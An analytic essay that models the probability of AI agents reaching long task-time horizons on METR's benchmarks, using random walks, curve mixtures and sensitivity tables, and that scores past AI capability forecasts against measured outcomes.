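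These ranges are enough to calculate a first set of probabilities. Suppose the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is equally likely to be too high or too low, with errors as large as METR's interval suggests. Then a forecaster in February 2026 would have given a 16% chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2026 and a 97% chance by the end of 2027. Reaching it by the end of 2026 would, in most cases, have required Opus 4.6's true horizon to be 29 hours or more.

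For the November run, a simple approximation replaces the random draws:

P(crossing by date) ≈ Φ((t/d − N) / s)

Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed value is less than x standard deviations above its mean, and s is the combined uncertainty in doublings. The 406 days from November 20 to the end of 2027 contain 3.1 doublings of 131 days, one more than the 2.1 needed. The example assumes a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings for the starting level, which corresponds to a 95% range of about 15 to 104 hours, somewhat wider than the interval METR gave for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1. Uncertainty in the doubling time contributes another 0.3, bringing s to about 0.77. The probability of crossing by the end of 2027 is then Φ(1.35), or 91%. The probability of crossing by the end of 2026 has dropped to about 1%.

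The approximation treats errors in the level and in the doubling time as independent, but they are correlated. If a task suite makes the newest models look more capable than they are, their horizons come out too long and the fitted doubling time too short, and both errors bring the crossing date forward. Treating the errors as independent therefore makes the range of crossing dates somewhat too narrow. METR avoided this problem by recalculating everything from each altered dataset.

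### Random variation in growth

The calculation so far treats the doubling time as uncertain but constant, whereas real progress is faster in some years than in others. ryan_greenblatt's estimated doubling times correspond to 2.0 doublings in 2024 and a rate of 2.7 a year in 2025, compared with a historical average of 1.7 a year.

A *random walk with drift* is a simple way to represent this. Each year the horizon grows by a random number of doublings with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A doubling time of 131 days makes μ about 2.8. The three growth rates differ from one another by roughly half a doubling, so the example uses σ = 0.5, although three numbers are too few to estimate σ well.

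The forecaster wants the date on which the horizon first reaches the threshold. A weak year afterwards doesn't matter, because the model that crossed it still exists. For a random walk, the time until this first crossing has an *inverse Gaussian distribution*:

P(crossing within t years) = Φ((μt − N) / (σ√t)) + e^(2μN/σ²) × Φ(−(μt + N) / (σ√t))

The first term is the probability that the walk is above the threshold at the deadline. The second is the probability that it crossed the threshold earlier and then fell back below it. The average time to cross is N/μ years, and the standard deviation is √(Nσ²/μ³).

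In the November run, the average is 270 days and the standard deviation is 56 days. If the starting level and the average pace were known exactly, the chance of crossing by the end of 2027 would be 98%. Adding random variation to the ranges already in the calculation lowers the chance from 91% to 88%.

Random variation makes the crossing dates of distant thresholds more uncertain, but the uncertainty grows more slowly than the distance. A horizon of one working month is 2.1 doublings away, and one 100 times as long, 16,700 hours, is 8.7 doublings away. The standard deviation of the crossing date for the longer horizon is 116 days, only about twice that for the working month, because years of faster and slower growth partly cancel out.

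In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) tested this kind of model, a random walk with drift, on the costs of 53 other technologies, many of which had fallen exponentially. They made forecasts using only the data available at various past dates and compared them with the actual costs. After they adjusted for how erratically each technology's costs changed, the forecast errors followed the same distribution no matter how far ahead the forecasts were.

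Their model also lets a shock in one year carry over into the next. Without that feature, the expected squared error of a forecast is:

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of the random change in a year, m is the number of yearly changes in the record, and τ is the number of years ahead being forecast. In the last bracket, τ represents the random changes still to come, and τ²/m represents the error in the average growth rate. That error repeats every year, so it comes to dominate long forecasts. The fraction in the middle accounts for estimating K from the same short record.

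With K at half a doubling, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is as follows.

| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 doublings | 1.5 doublings | 2.9 doublings |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

METR's record runs from early 2019 to late 2026, which gives about seven yearly changes. A forecast two years ahead should therefore be off by about one doubling, so if the predicted horizon is 1,000 hours, the actual one could easily be 500 or 2,000. The example's growth ranges imply almost the same error, 0.95 doublings, before counting uncertainty in the starting level.

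A forecaster who relies only on the fast pace since 2024 has at most three yearly changes to work from. At m = 3 the formula divides by zero, so the expected squared error is infinite and the forecaster can't rule out very large misses.

### Several curves and a chance of a break

A random walk still varies around one assumed trend. To allow for other trends, the forecaster calculates the probability under each curve and averages the results, weighted by how plausible each curve seems:

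P(crossing by date) = w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + …

The weights w add up to 1. The example uses four curves, one of which keeps the 131-day doubling time. An accelerating curve also starts at 131 days, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as might happen if the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic continued across the industry. A slow curve returns to 212 days per doubling, which could happen if growth in computing power slows as Whitfill and colleagues projected. The last curve levels off before the horizon reaches a working month.

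Each of the first three curves can also break. METR's record contains about one clear break in 7.7 years, or 0.13 a year, so the probability of no break in t years is e^(−0.13t). After a break, a curve in this example runs at either twice or half its previous pace, with equal probability.

| Curve | Weight | One-month horizon by end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
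| Constant 131 days | 50% | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Accelerating | 25% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Constant 212 days | 20% | 47% | 92% | over 99% |
| Levels off | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted average | | 76% | 93% | 95% |

The weights are illustrative. Several curves fit METR's data about equally well, so we can't calculate the weights from the data and have to rely on judgment about the causes of progress.

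The choice of curve makes little difference after 2027 for a threshold this close, unless progress stops, but it matters a lot for a threshold ten times as high. The chance of reaching 1,670 hours by the end of 2028 is 66% on the constant 131-day curve, 93% on the accelerating curve and 11% on the slow one.

All these curves also assume that a doubling beyond 40 hours adds as much difficulty as an earlier one. If it adds more, which Nguyen and Fithian consider possible, the slow curve deserves more weight.

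Averaging several models also gives only limited protection against error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Moore's law, which predicts costs from the date, with forecasts from Wright's law, which predicts them from cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. The same could happen with a date-based trend in AI horizons and a model based on computing power. Forecasters fit both to the same few years of progress, so an unexpected change that makes one forecast wrong will probably make the other wrong too.

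### From the horizon to advanced planning

The 93% for the end of 2028 is the chance that AI reaches a one-month horizon on METR's kind of task. To turn it into the chance that an advanced-planning system exists, the forecaster needs weights for several thresholds and a probability, q, that task horizons are a guide to planning at all:

P(system exists by date) = q × (w₁ × P(horizon reaches h₁) + w₂ × P(horizon reaches h₂) + …)

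Each threshold h is weighted by how likely it is to be the right one. A threshold ten times as high takes 3.3 more doublings to reach, or about 435 days at 131 days per doubling.

One argument for a fairly low threshold is that people can split long projects into shorter tasks. Cotra points out that teams routinely divide a month of software work, although several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging because each action depends on the one before. She thinks very few tasks need a year of unbroken work by one person. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep a project of any size moving, with some managing and the rest doing the individual tasks. One of her colleagues has therefore proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to do it.

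Cotra doubts that this would work completely. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that need no wider understanding might itself be a two-month task. Two months is 334 hours, one doubling above the one-month threshold. "Consistently" also implies a success rate above 50%. If it means 80%, and 50% horizons are about five times as long as 80% horizons, an agent that consistently does 80-hour tasks needs a 50% horizon of about 400 hours.

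Naam's comparison with company work suggests a higher threshold of about 5,500 hours. The example divides its weight among three thresholds to cover this range, with the largest share on the one-month threshold.

| Threshold | Weight | Reached by end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one working month) | 40% | 76% | 93% | 95% |
| 1,670 hours (ten working months) | 35% | 3% | 58% | 91% |
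| 16,700 hours (just over eight working years) | 25% | under 1% | 15% | 73% |

The example sets q at 0.7. The other 30% covers the possibility that judgment without quick feedback is a separate ability, in which case no horizon on checkable software tasks would be long enough. The final row of the next table gives the resulting dated probabilities, and the rows above it give what a forecaster would get by stopping earlier.

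| Uncertainty included so far | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level and doubling time, one-month threshold | 91% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Random variation in growth | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Several curves and possible breaks | 76% | 93% | 95% |
| Several thresholds | 32% | 61% | 88% |
| Whether horizons are a guide to planning | **22%** | **43%** | **62%** |

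Under these assumptions, the probability that an advanced-planning system will exist by the end of 2028 is somewhat below 50%. The figures are probably a little low in one respect, because the formula leaves out systems that could plan well despite a short measured horizon.

The formula also uses the same q for every curve, although fast growth in horizons could be a reason to lower q. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. A forecaster could therefore set q at 0.5 for the accelerating curve and raise it for the others to keep the average at 0.7. That lowers the probability for the end of 2028 by only about one percentage point.

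### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects the 43% for the end of 2028.

| Input | Pessimistic setting | Result | Optimistic setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 16,700 hours | 11% | 167 hours | 65% |
| Chance that horizons are a guide to planning | 0.4 | 25% | 0.9 | 55% |
| Curve | constant 212 days | 29% | accelerating | 59% |
| Starting level | 20 hours | 36% | 80 hours | 49% |
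| Direction of any break | always slower | 40% | always faster | 46% |

The threshold affects the probability most, by a wide margin. The calculation uses only the ratio of the threshold to the starting level, so doubling the threshold has the same effect as halving the starting level. But the threshold is much more uncertain. The example's thresholds differ by a factor of 100, or 6.6 doublings, while its 95% range for the starting level spans fewer than three doublings.

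The chance of a break has little effect on the result. Without breaks, the probability is still about 43%, because the possible speed-ups and slowdowns nearly cancel out. Breaks would matter more to someone sure that 16,700 hours was the right threshold. On the constant 131-day curve, the chance of reaching that threshold by the end of 2028 is 1% without breaks and 7% with them, because reaching it in time would require a sudden speed-up.

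Better long tasks would make the estimate of the starting level more precise, and another year of results would help distinguish between the curves. Neither would much reduce the uncertainty about the threshold or q, which both affect the answer more than the starting level does.

### Common errors

METR's bootstrap interval doesn't allow for a change in the pace of progress, so it is a mistake to read it as a forecast interval. METR's 2025 extrapolation put the one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, and every date in the fixed-trend table above falls before that range. METR had warned that most of its uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and from differences between its tasks and real ones, and that its calculation included neither.

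It also does not cover mistakes in the analysis. Correcting the fitting error that METR (2026) described in March moves a crossing date up to six weeks later if the task horizon doubles every 131 days.

Forecasters who widen these intervals because they are too narrow can count the same uncertainty twice. The yearly growth rates used to estimate σ include errors in measuring horizons, which the range for the starting level already covers. Similarly, a forecaster who gives weight to a slow curve because computing power may run short would count that risk again by also raising the chance of a slowdown.

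Double counting distorts the answer most when it involves the threshold. Suppose a forecaster raises the one-month threshold 33-fold, to 5,500 hours, because real work is messier than METR's tasks. The example's curves give about a 30% chance of reaching that threshold by the end of 2028, so with q at 0.7 the final probability is 21%. If the forecaster also lowers q to 0.4 because real work is messy, the final probability falls to 12%. Part of that drop is unjustified because the higher threshold already accounts for the messiness.

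The last common error is to ignore the delay between building a model and measuring it in public. A system exists once a company has built it, but METR plots horizons by release date. If the best unreleased models are four months ahead of the public ones, the probability for the end of 2028 rises from 43% to about 49%.

A forecast about METR's published results, by contrast, needs a downward adjustment for publication delays. According to METR, an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and the result can come out much later. METR added Gemini 3 Pro to its chart in February 2026, more than two months after Google released the model. A question such as "Will METR report a one-month horizon by the end of 2027?" should therefore get a lower probability than the 76% in the example, because a model could cross the threshold in autumn 2027 and still have no published horizon by the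 deadline.

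## How past forecasts and expert estimates have fared

It is too early to check a 43% chance for the end of 2028, but some forecasts made since March 2025 by extending the horizon trend have reached or nearly reached their target dates. Most of these were too low because the forecasters expected growth to slow at least part of the way back to its pre-2024 pace. Forecasts that assumed a much faster pace were mostly too high.

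### Forecasts of the horizon itself

The table compares forecasts with METR's measurements. The measurement for late 2026 is the work week (about 40 hours) that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra. METR and ryan_greenblatt published doubling times, so their figures for November 2026 apply those doubling times to the best horizon at the time.

| Forecast | Method | Prediction (stated range) | Outcome |
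|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | exponential fit since 2019 | 7 hours by November 2026 (5.5–12) | about 40 hours |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | superexponential curve | 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | 42 minutes |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | judgment, 170 days per doubling | 15 hours by November 2026 (no range) | about 40 hours |
| METR staff, late 2025 | informal poll | end of 2026: 68% chance of over 16 hours, 29% of over 32 | about 40 hours in November |
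| Cotra, January 2026 | trend, adjusted upward | 24 hours at the end of 2026 (15–40) | about 40 hours in November |
| Cotra, March 2026 | judgment after Claude Opus 4.6 | over 100 hours at the end of 2026 (no range) | about 40 hours in November |

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR based their main forecast on the whole record's task-horizon doubling time of 212 days, rather than the three to five months they had found for 2024. When projected from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute horizon, the faster trend has proved much more accurate.

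| Date and model | At 212 days per doubling | At 4 months per doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, GPT-5 | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 hours | 4.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9 hours | 6.7 hours | 12 hours |
| November 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 7.4 hours | 34 hours | about 40 hours |

Measurement error in 2025 can't explain the miss. Even with the low end of METR's interval for doubling time (171 days) and the high end of its interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon (94 minutes), the forecast for November 2026 would be only about 20 hours. METR's 80% range for when AI reaches a one-month horizon, late 2028 to early 2031, could still prove right, but only if each doubling now takes nearly a year or more.

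In August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out, ryan_greenblatt expected AI task horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years and to reach two weeks around the start of 2028. Since GPT-5, they have doubled about every 114 days. At that pace, the best models will reach two working weeks in March 2027, more than nine months earlier than forecast.

In the same post, ryan_greenblatt gave a 25% chance that the 80% horizon would reach one month by the start of 2028, which would have required it to double every 96 days. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about eight hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon, then doubling every 114 days would bring the 80% horizon to one month in spring 2028, only a few months after that deadline.

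That August forecast corrected for earlier expectations that had been too high. At the start of 2025, ryan_greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress fairly convincing, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached little more than two hours. The faster pace did continue, although the data had also looked consistent with a one-time bump when OpenAI released o3, followed by a return to the historical pace.

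*AI 2027* overestimated progress on the same measure. In tdo's discussion thread on LessWrong, a commenter read an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025 off the scenario's superexponential line, nearly six times what METR measured for Opus 4.5. The central settings of the model behind the scenario imply a much shorter horizon of about an hour. Another commenter pointed out that the scenario predicted that models would score 85% on the SWE-bench coding test by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%.

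In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario's forecasts. It wrote that coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than predicted. It had also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of the others, but found a lead of zero to two months.

### Forecasts with probabilities

The METR staff poll dates from late 2025, when the longest published horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. Ten to twelve people answered each question, and about half were technical researchers. The questions applied only if METR still reported a comparable measure at the end of 2026. The staff put the chance of that at about 60%, because the suite had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

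A lognormal curve through their two answers has a median of about 22 hours and puts 40 hours at roughly the 81st percentile. The result was higher than they expected, but not shockingly so. A *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If the horizon is above 32 hours, both events happened and the average score is 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to both questions.

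Cotra made her first forecast on January 14, 2026. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised that to 24 because growth might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The reported 40 hours equals her 80th percentile, with six weeks of the year left. At TH2's pace, the horizon would reach about 52 hours by December 31.

By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, because METR had measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. That guess looks too high on METR's new suite, though the year isn't over and companies have released stronger models than GPT-6 Astra.

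Cotra's revised forecast seems to have started from too high a horizon. Growing from 12 hours to 100 by the end of December requires doubling about every 108 days, almost exactly the pace METR reported in November. Working backward from 40 hours at that pace gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 6.5 hours in February, or somewhat more if the count starts from GPT-6 Astra's release. That is within METR's interval for Opus 4.6 and close to the values METR got when it corrected for noise or left out public tasks. Cotra had warned that she didn't take the 12 hours literally, but her new forecast still depended on it.

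### How firm the outcome is

The reported 40 hours is uncertain too, and plausible corrections would change several of these verdicts. The noise correction that METR tried in March 2026 lowers the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Those figures are for the old task suite, but most human times in the new suite are also estimates.

If GPT-6 Astra's horizon were cut by 30%, to 28 hours, the METR staff's Brier score would be an excellent 0.09, and Cotra's January median would be only slightly too low. A 60% cut, to 16 hours, would almost exactly match the forecast based on a 170-day doubling time. Even then, METR's March 2025 forecast would be too low by a factor of two.

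All the forecasts would look far too low on software tasks that are easy to check, where Redwood Research put the 50% horizon at between a month and several years as early as March 1, 2026. By contrast, Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google suggests 80% horizons of minutes.

### Other AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and assuming that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

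Many of the numbers come from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that also asks about METR's horizons. Most participants expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, had predicted six hours, with a range of about five to nine. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about eight hours, it is near the top of that range.

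| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most participants) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

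Three of Todd's five formal forecasts were right to within the stated range, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd's two benchmark forecasts were far too low, even though they were well above what most of the panel expected.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

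A forecast can be too low on one measure and too high on another. *AI 2027* expected the largest AI company to earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario's curve for task horizons, however, was far too steep in 2025. Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which still makes it one of the more accurate forecasts.

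Scoring forecasts in October, before their deadlines, also favors the conclusion that people expected progress to be too slow. A forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 has already failed if a model scores 94% in September, but a forecast of 100 hours by the same date can't be shown to be too high until January. An early review will therefore find more forecasts that were too low than too high. This makes a simple count of misses less informative, though it can't account for errors as large as those on FrontierMath.

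### Why most errors ran the same way

Forecasters in 2025 had to decide whether the fast growth in task horizons since 2024 would last, and many chose estimates between the faster recent trend and the slower historical one. ryan_greenblatt's doubling time of 170 days was about midway between the 135 days of early 2025 and the historical 210. Cotra's forecast was only a few hours above the slower trend. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two trends, but growth then stayed on the faster one.

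All these misses therefore have much the same cause, so the record is closer to one surprise than to six. If the pace had fallen back in 2026, as *METR Time Horizons* suggested it might, the same compromises would have produced horizons that were too high. The record doesn't justify shortening every future doubling time. The forecasts that predicted the fastest progress, the *AI 2027* curve and Cotra's March revision, have gained little accuracy from doing so on METR's measure.

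METR's interval for the doubling time described past growth, and growth since then has been well outside it. Forecasters who gave ranges for future horizons did better, although the outcome fell near the top of both the staff's distribution and Cotra's. With so few forecasts, all about the same quantity, we can't calculate a reliable correction, but a forecaster could reasonably widen a range for future horizons by about one doubling, mostly toward faster growth.

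### Current dates for more capable systems

Forecasts of stronger AI systems have changed much more than the measured trend. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's latest dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10. They all now think a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress substantially. An AI company would rather have this system and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI.

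| Forecaster and date | What must exist | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | AI that can fully automate AI research and development | 15% by the start of 2029, 45% by the start of 2033 |
| Eli Lifland, December 2025 | AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff | 50% by mid-2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely during 2027 |
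| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

None of these definitions matches an advanced-planning system. Replacing a coding staff may require little choice of goals, so it could happen earlier. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to plan research over long periods but might be poor at running a business. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would almost certainly qualify, so anyone who accepts the 35–65% should give an advanced-planning system at least as high a chance by the end of 2027, compared with 22% in the previous section's worked example.

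In under a year, Lifland went from expecting automated coding in 2032 to expecting a more demanding system in 2027. During 2025, he had been moving his forecasts later. The December 2025 forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, so its wide range covered most of the later shift to earlier dates.

The group's model has had one clear test. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress at least 1.7-fold by November. METR's assessment of Anthropic then implied a speedup of about 1.7-fold. This suggests that the model's range was too narrow, though METR's estimate is too uncertain to count this as a definite failure.

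The new dates come from several methods. Extending the recent growth in research taste linearly gives July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of how much faster AI makes them gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also kept only the runs of their full model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median for those runs is February 2027, and it is later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

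Filtering a model this way makes it match the new evidence without fixing whatever caused the miss. The runs that remain are unusual and may have reached 1.7-fold for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but couldn't reach strong conclusions. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, though they rely heavily on Anthropic's recent data.

### Shared data and a small circle

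Agreement among forecasters is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately, and many of the people in this section use the same METR chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes this reliance, and notes that the AI Futures Project called METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

The forecasters also work together. Cotra joined METR, whose measurements she forecasts. Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote the forecast behind *AI 2027* and helped produce METR's November 2026 results with Kinniment and colleagues. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which ran a survey of AI forecasts for 2025, helped write Epoch AI's analysis scoring that survey, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The survey was partly meant to track a view of the future like the one in *AI 2027*, so its questions may suit people who already think in those terms.

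Some forecasters openly defer to one another. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI's boost to research work was doubling every five months. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested about three and a half months, but Kokotajlo settled on a longer time partly out of deference to "Eli and Ryan". Judging by METR's report three months later, the deference moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

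The same news also shifts many forecasters' timelines at once. A commenter on ryan_greenblatt's post observed that GPT-5 had lengthened many people's timelines in August 2025. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that METR's report on Anthropic had shortened many people's timelines. If ten forecasters all move to 2027 after reading one report, their changes amount to one piece of evidence.

A standard formula shows how much correlated errors matter. Averaging n forecasts whose errors have a correlation of ρ is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

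n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.7, the average of ten forecasts is about as informative as 1.4 independent ones. The 0.7 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation among AI forecasters, but the correlation would have to be much lower for the average of ten to be as informative as five independent forecasts.

Superforecasters and the public are further from this circle, but they did worse than the AI experts in Todd's scoring, so independence alone doesn't make a forecast good. The people who follow the horizon data most closely have been better at predicting benchmarks, but they may share a mistaken assumption about something the benchmarks don't measure.

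### What a good record on benchmarks can show

The forecasts that can be scored so far mostly concern tests with checkable answers. In ryan_greenblatt's forecast, reaching an 80% horizon of one month was the first of three stages. The median forecast allowed about two more years for AI to fully automate research engineering, then perhaps another three months to a year and a half for the rest of AI research. METR's results show that the first stage is going faster than expected, but they don't measure how long the other two will take, and much of the disagreement between forecasters is about those two stages.

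*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that a benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better, because a small gain in score could mean a large gain in real ability or almost none. On this view, someone could predict every future point on METR's chart and still not know how quickly AI is approaching the ability to run a long project. The objection is weaker for time horizons than for most scores, since hours of human work have a meaning outside the test, but a doubling of the time horizon still doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in planning ability.

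The evidence is mixed on how well benchmark gains carry over to the real world. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas, but AI found new ideas in mathematics years ahead of that forecast. This is a success outside benchmarks, though proofs, like benchmark answers, can be checked. Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on employment and GDP by now were right, even though models scored higher on tests than most forecasters predicted.

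Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work in METR's November update. None of the horizon forecasts covered that part of the update. To build a track record relevant to planning, a forecaster would need to predict results on open-ended work, such as the date when METR's staff first judge an AI-designed evaluation good enough to use.
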